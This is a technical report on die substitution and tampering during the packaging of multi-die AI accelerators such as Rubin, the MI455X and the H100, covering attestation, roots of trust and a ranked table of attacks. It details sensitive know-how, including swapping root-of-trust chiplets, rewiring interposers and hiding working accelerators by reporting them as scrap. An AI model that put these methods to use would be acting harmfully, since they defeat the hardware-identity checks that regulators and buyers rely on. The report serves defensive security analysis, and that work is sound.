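# Die substitution and tampering in the packaging of multi-die AI accelerators

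## How a multi-die AI accelerator is made and identified

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running neural networks. Leading accelerators now combine several pieces of silicon, called dies, with stacks of memory on a shared base, in a package sold as one part. A packaging house, which may be a division of the chipmaker or a separate company, assembles the package. Once the part is in a server, it can identify itself to a remote party with a cryptographic signature, typically produced by one die. The packaging house placed the other dies beside that one, so a buyer who relies on the signature also relies on the packaging house, unless something checks its work.

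Designers split their chips into smaller dies for two reasons. First, a lithography scanner, the machine that prints circuits on a wafer, exposes a field of about 830 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Second, one defect can ruin a whole die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. The chip designer AMD has taken this approach furthest, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes its strategy as a bet that bad joints between small dies will cost less than bad large dies would.

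A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in one package. A silicon interposer is a slice of silicon under the dies that carries the wires between them. It is passive if it holds only wires and active if it also holds circuits. 2.5D packaging means placing dies side by side on an interposer and mounting the interposer on a package substrate. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies on a base die. HBM is in the same package as the compute die because the connection between them needs far more wires, and far shorter ones, than a circuit board can provide.

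### From wafer to finished part

The dominant 2.5D process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), named for the order of its steps. It belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a conference paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, describes the process. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains the original variant, CoWoS-S, more plainly.

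The foundry makes the interposer first. It etches narrow holes into a blank wafer and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which will later carry power and signals vertically. It then lays several layers of copper wiring on top. Patel and colleagues stress that the interposer has no transistors, so a CoWoS-S interposer is strictly passive. At this stage the vias stop partway through the wafer.

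Meanwhile, the compute dies come off their own production line, still joined together as a wafer. In a step called wafer sort, a tester presses fine probes onto each die and runs electrical patterns through it. According to *Test Flow for Advanced Packages* (2017) by Amkor, one of the large outside assembly companies, this step tests function, and performance is tested later. The dies will eventually connect through microbumps, which are solder joints far smaller than ordinary ones. Das Sharma notes in *UCIe 2.0 Specification* that testers can probe ordinary bumps but not microbumps, so they have to reach the circuits through other contacts.

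In dicing, a saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies, and the dies that passed testing go forward as "known good". The memory maker does the equivalent for its HBM stacks and ships them complete.

The next step is to attach the dies to the interposer wafer. A machine coats the wafer with flux, picks up each known-good die and memory stack, turns it face down and sets it on its pads. The microbumps are only 30 to 60 micrometres apart. An oven then melts the solder to join the parts to the wafer. Resin fills the gaps under the dies, and a second bake hardens it. More resin then encapsulates the dies from above, and polishing flattens the surface.

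The packaging house then flips the whole wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, until the buried ends of the vias appear. Amkor notes that nobody can check an interposer before this, because the vias have no exposed far end to connect to. In the sequence Patel and colleagues describe, the expensive dies are already soldered on by then.

In the last physical steps, the packaging house adds larger solder bumps to the interposer's underside, cuts the wafer into individual modules and solders each module to a package substrate, a laminated board that spreads the connections out to a spacing a circuit board can use. It then adds a stiffening ring or a metal lid. Final test exercises the package through its external pins, and some products also go through a system-level test that runs them as a real machine would. Das Sharma warns that some chiplets may have no direct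 path to those pins, and that an engineer can't connect a logic analyser inside a package. Final test therefore gives good evidence that the assembly works, but weaker evidence about each die in it.

Very large silicon interposers are hard to make without defects, so in a newer variant, CoWoS-L, Hu and colleagues replace the single interposer with small silicon bridges set in moulding compound, with wiring layers above and below. Their test package had three logic dies, eight memory stacks and more than ten bridge dies. The interposer in such a package is itself an assembly of dies, which add to the die count and also have to be picked and placed.

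### Who holds the parts at each step

The company that sells an accelerator under its name may not handle the silicon until the part is finished. NVIDIA (2026) states in its annual report that it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. According to the report, it gets wafers from TSMC and Samsung and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, uses CoWoS for packaging, and has contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Who has custody of the dies during packaging depends mainly on whether the foundry or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company does the packaging.

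| Step | Foundry packages its own wafers | Outside assembly company packages |
|---|---|---|
| Making the interposer | Foundry | A foundry, which ships it to the assembly company |
| Making compute wafers | Foundry | Foundry, which ships wafers or dies |
| Wafer test and dicing | Foundry or a hired test company | Foundry or assembly company |
| Making memory stacks | Memory maker, which ships to the foundry | Memory maker, which ships to the assembly company |
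| Attachment, encapsulation, thinning | Foundry | Assembly company |
| Mounting on the substrate | Foundry or its subcontractor | Assembly company |
| Final test | Foundry or a hired test company | Assembly company or a hired test company |
| Building boards and servers | Contract manufacturer | Contract manufacturer |

Patel and colleagues explain that the first arrangement became normal for accelerators because a leading foundry already holds the compute wafers and can also make the interposer, which is a wafer-fab product. ASE and Amkor, the best-known outside packaging companies, have to buy the interposer or bridge from a foundry such as UMC. The conference presentation *Development of 2.5D and 3D IC Fabrication and Assembly Technologies* (2015) notes that some assembly sequences also need a round trip to the wafer fab.

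Using one foundry to make the compute dies, make the interposer and join them probably reduces the risk of theft or mix-ups in transit, because there are fewer handovers. But it also means that no outside party compares what went in with what came out. When two companies split the work, an auditor can at least compare their shipping and receiving counts.

TSMC still packages most of the top products of late 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is competing for CoWoS?"), reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that major customers will need about 1.38 million wafers in 2026, including 780,000 for NVIDIA. Capacity is short, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese reporting, reports that TSMC plans to expand from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price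 increase* relays an unconfirmed report of a steep price rise.

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that the shortage is pushing demand to other foundries and to outside assembly and test firms. The alternatives include Samsung's I-Cube, ASE's and Amkor's own lines, and Intel's EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges.

TSMC's outsourcing of packaging to Amkor may be the most consequential shift for custody, though customers may barely see it. In a joint press release in June 2026, the two companies announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will procure advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona (Amkor, 2026). An earlier TSMC announcement had named CoWoS among the technologies the two might use there. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki gives 2028 as the planned start of production at Amkor's new plant. Under this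 kind of agreement, a chip designer can place an order with TSMC and have Amkor join the dies. An assurer who checks only the company named on the purchase order would then examine TSMC's plant instead of Amkor's.

### What is inside current accelerators

NVIDIA's Rubin is the simpler of the two flagship designs. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two compute dies, each as large as a scanner can print, with eight HBM stacks and the input/output circuits moved to separate chiplets. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip* gives the memory as 288 GB of HBM4 per package. It also reports that NVIDIA had started counting dies instead of packages, so a rack with as many packages as the 72-GPU Blackwell rack was going to be labeled 144. Anyone reconciling an inventory of "GPUs" needs to know whether a document counts dies or packages.

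AMD's Instinct MI455X has many more parts. In its white paper on the underlying architecture, CDNA 5, AMD lists eight accelerator dies that do the arithmetic, two fabric and cache dies, two I/O dies and twelve stacks of HBM4, for a total of twenty-four parts and 320 billion transistors. Four accelerator dies sit on top of each fabric die, so the package combines true 3D stacking with 2.5D assembly. ServeTheHome adds that the two I/O dies are physically identical but do different jobs depending on which end of the package they occupy. A correct description of the package therefore has to record each die's position as well as its type.

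| Product | Compute dies | Other logic dies | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2 | Separate I/O chiplets | 8 HBM4 stacks | CoWoS-L |
| AMD MI455X | 8 | 2 fabric and cache, 2 I/O | 12 HBM4 stacks | CoWoS-L |
| AMD MI350 series | 8 | 2 I/O | 8 HBM3E stacks | CoWoS-S |
| AMD MI300X | Up to 8 | 4 I/O | 8 HBM stacks | CoWoS-S |

The older rows come from AMD's white paper on the previous architecture, CDNA 4, and from TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, except for the packaging variant, which comes from ServeTheHome. The term "I/O die" refers to different parts in the MI350 and the MI455X. In the MI350, it is the large base die under the compute dies, whose successor in the MI455X is the fabric and cache die. The MI455X's I/O die is a new part. AMD's CDNA 5 paper also refers once to an "MID" chiplet without defining it. ServeTheHome puts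 the I/O dies on the same manufacturing process, so "MID" is probably another name for them.

These lists also leave out some of the silicon. The CDNA 5 paper states that the MI455X uses CoWoS-L, whose interposer contains bridge dies, but AMD doesn't count them. The paper also doesn't mention blank filler dies, which are pieces of silicon without working circuits that a packaging house can add to keep an assembly flat and stiff. Their absence from a customer-facing paper is weak evidence that the package has none. Counting memory by the stack leaves out even more dies. AMD describes the MI350's memory stacks as twelve dies high, so its eight stacks contain 96 memory dies and eight base dies, compared with ten logic dies in the rest of the list. A published inventory lists the functions a customer pays for, so a person who has to confirm the contents of a package needs a bill of materials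 instead.

### Who designs the dies

Packages full of parts from unfamiliar companies are mostly still to come, though discussions of chiplet security often assume them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) argues for strong defences against such parts, but concedes that nearly all chiplets in existing 2.5D systems have one designer and one separate manufacturer. For example, AMD designs every logic die in the MI455X, and TSMC makes them.

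Memory is the exception, and it accounts for a large share of the dies. NVIDIA buys its HBM from three companies, each of which designs its own stacks. Today's accelerators therefore already combine dies from several vendors, but the memory vendors supply a standardised component, and a single designer knows the internals of all the compute dies.

An open chiplet market would remove that advantage. *ToSHI*, a survey by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues of security risks in this kind of assembly, describes an integrator who buys chiplets from several makers, sometimes through distributors, without access to the chiplets' design files or test patterns. Only the original design house could then judge whether a chiplet was sound, and it would have no reason to share what it knows. Williams and colleagues expect economics to push the industry toward such a market in the near term. UCIe, an open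 standard for links between chiplets, is meant to make that market practical.

### How a single die proves its identity

The method for identifying a single die is older than chiplets and works the same way inside a package. The die signs messages with a private key, *sk*, that should exist nowhere else. Anyone with the matching public key, *pk*, can check those signatures but can't produce them.

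The die can store its private key in fuses, microscopic links that change state permanently. It can instead derive the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns random manufacturing variation into an identifier. In one common design, each cell in a block of memory settles to 0 or 1 at power-up, depending on tiny imbalances between its transistors. The resulting pattern is nearly the same each time on one die but differs from die to die. A few cells flip between readings, so the die also stores error-correction data, which it uses to recover the same key each time. The advantage of a PUF is that the die holds no stored key that someone could read out while the power is off.

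Before a key can identify a die, someone must record which die it belongs to, a step called enrolment. For a signing key, the maker records the public key *pk* and issues a certificate, which is a statement signed by the maker that *pk* belongs to the die with a given model and serial number. For a PUF without a signing key, the maker records a set of inputs and the die's responses, and checks later responses against that record.

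Enrolment needs a powered die on a tester, so in practice it happens around wafer test or final test. At final test, the packaging house may be running the tester. If the tester generates the key and writes it into the fuses, its operator could keep a copy. If the die generates the key itself, only *pk* leaves the die, but the maker still relies on the operator to report honestly which public keys came from genuine dies.

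After that, proving identity takes one exchange:

1. The verifier, perhaps a cloud customer's server, picks a fresh random number *n* and sends it as a challenge.
2. The die computes a measurement *m*, a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and returns *m*, its certificate and the signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one value follows the other.
3. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate, then uses *pk* to check σ against *m* and the number it sent. An old recorded answer fails, because it contains a different *n*.
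4. The verifier compares *m* with the fingerprints of approved firmware.

A signed report of this kind, which proves a device's identity and state to a remote party, is called an attestation. It depends on the root of trust, the circuit that holds the key and runs the first code after power-on, because that code measures whatever runs next and no earlier code exists to measure it.

AMD states that the MI455X has a "silicon root of trust" and supports SPDM, a standard message format for device authentication. It doesn't specify which of the twelve logic dies holds the signing key. If one die holds it, the signature will verify no matter what the packaging house joined to that die, unless the die can check the other eleven logic dies and the twelve memory stacks before it signs.

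## What a packaging house could swap, add or rewire

A packaging house can therefore falsify a part's identity by leaving the signing die in place and changing something around it. Some of these changes need only dies already on site, while others need a leading-edge foundry and a stolen key.

### What the packaging house has and what it lacks

The adversary is a packaging house, or a group of its employees, that wants a finished part whose signed report doesn't match its contents. The house already has the dies, memory stacks, interposers and substrates for its ordinary work, along with the machines that join them and drawings that show where each piece goes. It often runs the final test too, so the people who made a change may also control the test that would catch it.

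Dies also reach the packaging house with many debug and test modes still accessible, according to MITRE's *CWE-1297*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses. Confidential data can then leak through accidental sharing, a weakness in the house's IT systems or a malicious insider. The worst example MITRE gives is a stored key that unlocks every device in a generation, and MITRE advises chipmakers to wipe such secrets before shipping. Designers can't simply close the test modes, because testers need them. IEEE's *Security Initiative Update*, a slide deck from the security group of an industry packaging roadmap, describes this conflict between testing, which requires as much control over a circuit and visibility into it as possible, and security, which requires restricting both.

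A packaging house normally lacks a fab for logic dies, the designer's circuit layouts, and the signing key the designer uses to certify die keys. A foundry that does its own packaging, such as TSMC, already has the fab and the layouts, so only its own departments would have to cooperate on a change that requires a new die. When Amkor packages TSMC's wafers, the two companies would have to cooperate, which is harder to arrange and hide. Neither company needs the designer's signing key to do its job.

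Timing also limits what the house can do. *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb's paper on how a chiplet can check its neighbours, points out that chiplets are hard to service or change after assembly. Realistically, a swap has to happen between dicing and encapsulation, while the dies are still loose.

### Why a part number is easy to copy and a key is hard

Anyone who has read a part number off a lid, or out of a register in a die, can put the same number on another part. Vashistha and colleagues describe the usual form of this fraud, remarking, in which a counterfeiter strips the old marking with chemicals, applies a new one and forges the paperwork. A verifier that accepts any part with the expected number cannot detect this.

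With a die key, by contrast, the verifier sees only signatures over fresh challenges, never the private key *sk*. A copier therefore needs *sk* or a valid certificate for another key.

An attacker could in principle obtain both. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) warns that once a chip leaves the foundry for packaging and distribution, attackers can extract its keys by microprobing (touching its internal wires with fine needles), laser fault injection or circuit editing with a focused ion beam. A PUF doesn't rule this out, because an attacker who captures the key while the die is using it can store that key in another die's fuses without reproducing the random variation it came from. But these attacks are laboratory work on one die at a time, they can destroy the die, and each yields a key for only that die unless the designer used the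 same key in many parts.

Two easier routes depend on how the designer handles its keys. If the tester generates the keys, its operator can keep copies, although a verifier that logs identities may notice two parts presenting the same certificate. A thief who stole the designer's signing key could certify any number of false dies.

So "hard to copy" is a fair description of a well-managed die key. But it applies only to the die that holds the key, and most of the changes below don't alter that die.

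### Replacing the root-of-trust chiplet

Whoever controls the root of trust controls the measurement *m*, and therefore everything the package reports. An imitation root of trust could report approved firmware while the accelerator ran something else, or report the identity of a different model.

An imitation die would have to fit the same microbumps, exchange the right messages with its neighbours at start-up, and hold a key with a valid certificate. How hard the silicon is to make depends heavily on where the designer put the root of trust. If it is a small separate chiplet on an older process, a government could make it. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Chiplet Security Risks Underestimated*, that state-funded groups could clone a die of about a million transistors and add a malicious function to it. He counted even 22-nanometre technology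 as several generations old. If the root of trust is instead part of a large I/O or compute die, the imitator has to reproduce the whole die.

A foundry can do better by altering the genuine design. Perez and Pagliarini (2021) showed this in fabricated chips in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. They took a finished 65-nanometre layout containing four encryption cores and added a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, to each core, using the design flow engineers use for late corrections. Each Trojan leaked its core's key through the chip's power consumption, and the attack worked on every sample they tested. They report that mounting the attack takes a little over an hour, which presumably covers editing the layout but not making the wafers. A die altered this way would go through enrolment as genuine and receive a valid certificate, so no one would have to steal a key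 first. But only a foundry, or someone who can change what the foundry prints, can carry out this attack.

An imitation without a valid key fails the first time anyone checks its certificate, so an ordinary identity check at final test is a strong barrier if someone other than the packaging house runs it. However, if two products use the same root-of-trust chiplet and the designer enrols it before packaging, the packaging house can, without outside help, fit a chiplet enrolled for one product into the other. Every signature would still verify, so only a record of which root-of-trust serial number belongs in which package would expose the swap.

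All of these risks apply to proposals that use such a chip to enforce agreements between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which calls the chip a guarantee processor, suggests locking fab machines to the approved design, so that making any other would need authorisation from a representative of an international body. It also suggests testing every finished processor independently and calls for oversight of how the components are installed. If the guarantee processor is inside the accelerator package, the packaging house installs it.

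### Replacing a compute die

The easy way to swap dies is to use genuine ones of a lower grade. Designers grade compute dies by speed and number of working cores. A packaging house that handles several grades could fit worse dies than the order specifies and sell the better ones elsewhere. Vashistha and colleagues warn about lower-grade chiplets in packages sold as high-grade, and note that out-of-specification chiplets can be hard to find with system-level testing.

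The packaging house could also fit better dies than those recorded. A buyer would benefit, but the part could then do more computing than its recorded identity implies, which matters to anyone who uses identity to separate permitted accelerators from restricted ones. The extra capability is usable only if fuses or firmware don't switch it off. Ordinary tests are much less likely to catch an upgrade than a downgrade, because a speed test sets a minimum that a faster die easily meets.

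Dies recovered from used packages are a less likely source. Vashistha and colleagues think that removing a chiplet from a finished package takes considerable effort and may break it, so a recycler would probably rather resell the whole package.

A harder attack uses a compute die built or altered to misbehave. Williams and colleagues write that a malicious chiplet on a shared interconnect could read, forge, modify or divert its neighbours' traffic, or insert itself between two dies that are communicating. They also describe an attack on cache coherence, the mechanism that keeps different dies' copies of memory consistent. A Trojan sends messages that are legal under the protocol but overwrite memory its die has no permission to use. The operating system doesn't detect this because coherence works below the level at which the system checks permissions.

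Copying a die as large as a scanner can print, from scratch, requires a leading-edge fab and the complete layout, which puts it far beyond a packaging house and probably beyond most governments. An attacker could more realistically alter the design at the foundry that already makes the die. For current accelerators, the threat is therefore the designer's own manufacturer, which the designer also has to trust for every other die.

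Mick Posner of the design-tool company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that where one company designs all the compute dies, the chance of a malicious chiplet entering the supply chain was probably "pretty low". This is a vendor's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the prerequisites. Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020), in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, explain that it would not hold in an open chiplet market, because the usual defences against Trojans work during design and a company that buys finished chiplets as black boxes takes no part in that stage. They propose using functionally diverse chiplets to detect Trojans, which is possible only for functions that more than one kind of chiplet can perform.

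### Replacing a memory stack

Memory is the easiest part to replace with another genuine one, because several vendors already supply it with a standard interface. A packaging house that has stacks from different makers, or of different speed grades, can mix them without help. The replacement has to pass tests of capacity, speed and error rate. A genuine stack that passes does the same job as the intended one, so the swap mostly damages the record of where the parts came from. Stacks without signing keys can be identified at best by a readable number, which has the same weakness as any part number.

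A malicious stack is much more serious. Everything the compute dies store in it passes through the base die, in readable form if the accelerator doesn't encrypt its memory. A hostile base die could copy this data or change it. Copying is of limited use by itself, since the stack has no route of its own out of the package. Changing data is more useful to an attacker targeting identity. The root of trust measures firmware when it loads, and if the firmware then runs from HBM, a malicious stack could return different instructions later. The signed *m* would still match the approved list but would no longer describe what was running.

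The packaging house can't build such a stack from what it has. Stacks arrive complete, so replacing the base die would mean having a new one fabricated and stacking memory dies on it. That takes a memory maker, or at least a foundry and a company with stacking equipment. The standard interface helps the attacker a little, because less of the necessary design data is secret than for a compute die.

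### Adding a die

An added die can do very little on a passive interposer unless wires reach it. This limit matters most for blank filler dies, which are attractive places to hide something because an image of the package is supposed to show silicon there. An interposer designed for a blank doesn't need to carry power or signals to it, so a working die put there would probably do nothing unless the packaging house also changed the wiring or found another way to power it.

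A die with power but no signal connections could still eavesdrop. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chiplet with an antenna could pick up a neighbour's activity. They simulated a small 130-nanometre circuit that combines an 8-bit input with an 8-bit key and passes the result through one step of AES, a standard cipher. They recorded the circuit's supply current for all 256 possible inputs and compared the traces with the predictions for each of the 256 possible keys. The correct key stood out. They then used the traces in a 3D electrical simulation of the coupling to a second chiplet, and report that the signals captured there still carried information related to the first chiplet's work.

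This is weak evidence about accelerators. The simulated circuit had nothing else running nearby, while a real compute die has billions of transistors switching at once. Di Natale and colleagues also assume that the observing chiplet is a legitimate part of the design and can digitise the signal it receives, process or export it, and observe the same operation many times. A covert die would need the same capabilities. However, they cite earlier work in which one chip on a circuit board sensed another's activity through the shared power supply, so an antenna may not be necessary. Vashistha and colleagues expect a malicious chiplet to pick up such signals with orders of magnitude better sensitivity and resolution. If an eavesdropper did recover the root of trust's key, the attacker could use it in an imitation.

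An added die wired into a link between two other dies could do everything a malicious chiplet on the interconnect can, including altering messages as they pass. The attacker would need a cooperating interposer maker, a foundry, detailed knowledge of the link, and circuits fast enough to relay traffic without breaking the link's timing.

Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding an extra die because they check that the intended functions work, and an idle die doesn't make any of them fail. The die might draw a little extra current, but high-power accelerators vary enough from one to the next that a small excess would be easy to miss. The main way to find it is to image the package and count the dies.

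### Altering the interposer's wiring

Altered wiring in a passive interposer can only connect, disconnect or lengthen paths. Vashistha and colleagues describe changes to the connections between chiplets that bypass a security module or expose the traffic between dies. Rewiring alone doesn't change which dies are in the package, so the reported identity stays correct, but the package can lose protections that the owner thinks come with that identity.

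The interposer's maker has to take part, because it patterns the wiring into metal layers before assembly. Far more fabs could make an interposer than a current compute die. Deric and Holcomb describe a commercial passive interposer made on a 65-nanometre process, and Williams and colleagues give 65 or 90 nanometres as typical even for active ones. The maker also already has the layout, and Vashistha and colleagues point out that it can use this to infer something about what each chiplet does.

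CoWoS-L may make tampering even easier, because a packaging house that itself lays down the wiring layers around the silicon bridges could presumably change those layers without involving anyone else.

Some research also considers interposers that an attacker could rewire after sale. In *InterPUF*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) design a defence for interposers with programmable switches, but they note that most interposers have fixed metal routing and that programmable ones remain a research topic. The wiring of an accelerator sold today is fixed once it leaves the packaging house.

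Continuity and link tests should catch a missing or misdirected connection, but an extra branch on a working wire is harder to detect. Deric and Holcomb estimate how much a probe would delay signals on such a wire. A typical link uses *E* = 0.85 picojoules per bit at *V* = 0.9 volts, which implies a capacitance of *C* ≈ *E*/*V*² ≈ 1 picofarad. A good probe adds about 0.04 picofarads, so signals would arrive roughly 4% later. Deric and Holcomb didn't test this estimate, which concerns a circuit built to measure tiny delays. An ordinary link adjusts its own timing until data gets through reliably, so it would probably compensate for such a small delay.

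### Building packages that nobody reports

Besides altering parts, the packaging house could build genuine accelerators and leave them out of its reports. It would then have valuable products to sell, and the buyer would get computing power that is not listed in any register.

Vashistha and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the house would need to obtain extra chiplets for every extra package. That objection is reasonable if the house tries to order the parts openly. An extra MI455X would need twelve logic dies and twelve memory stacks, from at least two kinds of supplier, plus an interposer and a substrate.

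A packaging house could also keep working accelerators by reporting them as scrap. Some packages fail final test, and each reported failure explains why a full set of parts is missing. If a house starts *N* packages, a fraction *y* of them work, and it reports a smaller fraction *r*, it can keep *N*(*y* − *r*) working packages with all their dies. At 100,000 starts, understating the yield by one percentage point lets the house keep 1,000 accelerators. No foundry, memory maker or designer has to cooperate, and the accelerators pass every electrical and functional test because nothing is wrong with them. The defence is to make the house return its scrap or prove that the scrap was destroyed, and to have someone else check a share of the reported failures.

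How much the designer's keys help depends on when the designer enrols the dies. If the designer certifies dies at wafer test, every die has a valid identity before it reaches the packaging house, and an unreported package will attest as genuine. If the designer issues the certificate only after final test, an unreported package has none. *ICtoken* (2024), which proposes tracking each chip with a blockchain token, relies on enrolment after final test: chips that a manufacturer builds in secret never get enrolled under the design owner's account, so nobody can sell them under the original brand. It adds active metering, in which a chip doesn't work until the design owner unlocks it. This is a stronger measure, because a missing certificate doesn't deter a buyer who wants unrecorded computing power and has no need for the accelerator to attest.

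### What the published threat models assume

Three papers on chiplet security tabulate who might attack and how. ToSHI, the survey by Vashistha and colleagues, divides the supply chain most finely. The other two, *SAFE-SiP* and *AuthenTree* (both Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), propose ways to authenticate chiplets. They use "integrator" for the company that designs the package and chooses its chiplets, whereas ToSHI uses it for the company that assembles the chiplets.

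| Paper | Case | Untrusted parties | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToSHI | Scenario 1 | Interposer foundry | Trojans, poor reliability, design theft |
| ToSHI | Scenario 2 | Interposer foundry, packaging house, package tester | Trojans, design theft, overproduction |
| ToSHI | Scenario 3 | Distributors and end users | Reverse engineering |
| SAFE-SiP | Scenario A | Chiplet vendors, interposer and packaging foundry | Side-channel attacks, probing |
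| SAFE-SiP | Scenario B | Integrator, interposer and packaging foundry | Extraction of chiplet signatures |
| SAFE-SiP | Scenario C | Interposer and packaging foundry | Trojans, overproduction |
| AuthenTree | Vendor's view | Integrator, foundry | Theft and duplication of chiplet designs |
| AuthenTree | Integrator's view | Chiplet vendors, foundry | Counterfeit chiplets, malicious start-up |
| AuthenTree | No named perspective | Foundry | Trojans, overproduction |

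ToSHI allows for untrusted chiplets in all three of its scenarios. Its Scenario 2 is the closest match to a dishonest packaging house and the only row that treats the package tester as a separate party that might also be untrusted. SAFE-SiP's Scenario C covers similar ground. None of the tables lists swapping one die for another as a separate attack. Two papers by Tashdid and colleagues do mention it: *AuthenTree* names substitution in its text, and *InterPUF* includes it among the capabilities it considers.

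These tables are weak evidence that the attacks are feasible. SAFE-SiP treats the interposer manufacturer and the packager as one adversary, and AuthenTree assumes that packaging facilities can insert Trojans. Those assumptions fit a foundry that packages its own wafers, but an outside assembly company may not have the fab they require. ToSHI lists overproduction under Scenario 2 in its table, but its text describes overproduction of whole packages as unlikely. The two later papers also list overproduction, without explaining where the extra dies would come from. Perez and Pagliarini did demonstrate a Trojan at 65 nanometres, but in a logic chip altered at the layout stage. Their work doesn't show that a packaging house could do the same, or that anyone has done it to an interposer.

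The proposed defences also rest on generous assumptions. In *AuthenTree*, Tashdid and colleagues assume that chiplet signatures are hard to clone, but key extraction puts that in doubt. In *InterPUF*, they assume that enrolment takes place in a trusted environment, yet a packaging house may be running the tester. The tampering experiment in *AuthenTree* flips bits in a signature and confirms that its SHA-256 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, changes, as it should for any change in input. This shows that the scheme detects a wrong signature, but not that a tampered package produces one.

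Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge in *SAFE-SiP* that authentication can't detect a Trojan that leaves the signature circuits intact, and that their scheme checks where a chiplet came from but not whether its vendor can be trusted. The tables are useful checklists of parties and motives, but a reviewer has to add the parts, design data and cooperation that each attack needs.

### How the changes compare

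In the table below, difficulty runs from 1 (easiest) to 9, and harm means harm to a scheme that uses chip identity to establish which accelerators exist and what they are. Both are judgements based on the prerequisites above, not measurements. The order would change for some designs. For example, a root of trust built into a large compute die would be about as hard to imitate as that die.

| Difficulty | Change | Who has to take part | Harm to the scheme |
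|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine compute die or memory stack of the wrong grade | Packaging house alone | Low to medium: the recorded grade is wrong, which matters most if the part is faster than stated |
| 2 | Genuine root-of-trust chiplet enrolled for another product | Packaging house alone, if products share the chiplet | High: the part gives the wrong model with a valid signature |
| 3 | Unreported packages from genuine dies | Packaging house alone, if it also runs final test and reports scrap | High: working accelerators are missing from every record |
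| 4 | Altered interposer wiring | Interposer maker, or possibly the packaging house alone for CoWoS-L | Low by itself: the identity stays correct but protections may not work |
| 5 | Added die with power but no signal wiring | Foundry for the die, interposer maker for the power | Low, unless it recovers a signing key |
| 6 | Added die wired into a link | Foundry, interposer maker, someone with the link's design data | High: it can alter what other dies report |
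| 7 | Malicious memory stack | Memory maker, or a foundry and a stacking company | Medium to high: the measured firmware may not be what runs |
| 8 | Imitation of a small root-of-trust chiplet | Foundry, plus a stolen die key or the designer's signing key | Very high: every report from the part can be false |
| 9 | Malicious compute die | Leading-edge foundry with the designer's layout | High: it can interfere with other dies while the package attests normally |

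## Choosing where the root of trust sits and which dies it protects

How much a packaging house gains from swapping a die depends largely on where the designer puts the root of trust. It can be part of a compute die, a small separate security chiplet, or circuits in an active interposer. The designer can also leave the key in the compute die and bond a protection die over it, so that the part won't start if someone removes or alters the protection die. The table gives the likely result of a swap for each placement, assuming the root of trust doesn't authenticate neighbouring dies in some further way.

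| Placement | Swap of the die with the root of trust | Swap of another logic die | Swap of a memory stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | The part reports the new die's true identity | No change in the report | No change in the report |
| Security chiplet | The part takes on another identity with the same compute dies | No change in the report | No change in the report |
| Active interposer | The part loses its monitors | The new die inherits the old one's identifier and its limits on memory access | The new stack inherits the old one's position |
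| Protection die over the compute die | No boot if the swap follows pairing, no effect if it comes before | No change for dies outside the cover | No change in the report |

### On the compute die: NVIDIA's H100

The H100, which predates NVIDIA's two-die parts, is the easy case because it has only one compute die. Its root of trust supports confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a GPU without giving the cloud operator access to the customer's data. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains how the GPU identifies itself. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on each GPU, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports, and certifies that key with the fused one.

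Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed more of the design from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100 server. They write that the GPU derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The signed report holds 64 records, each with a hash of something the GPU measured, and they give firmware and configuration as examples. They don't mention a record for the serial number of a memory stack, or for any other physical part.

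An assurer should ask about those destroyed copies, because they mean the key was outside the die at some point. Gu and colleagues say the fusing happens during "silicon manufacturing", which suggests a step before packaging, but neither account specifies where it is done or who does it.

The strength of this placement is that the identity can't be separated from the silicon that does the arithmetic. If a packaging house fits a different genuine H100 die, the part correctly reports that die's identity. To produce a false report, an attacker would need a stolen key and an imitation of a very large die to put it in.

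The weakness is everything around that die. Nertney lists software attacks and "basic physical attacks" as in scope for the H100, and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. His example of a basic attack is an interposer on a bus, meaning a probe board plugged in between a device and its connector to record the traffic, not the silicon interposer inside the package. NVIDIA encrypts the links that such a probe could reach, but leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package secure against common tools of this kind.

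Gu and colleagues more specifically exclude anyone who opens the package to probe its internal connections or its HBM, arguing that this is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS*, find the same assumption throughout GPU security research, going back to Graviton, an early design.

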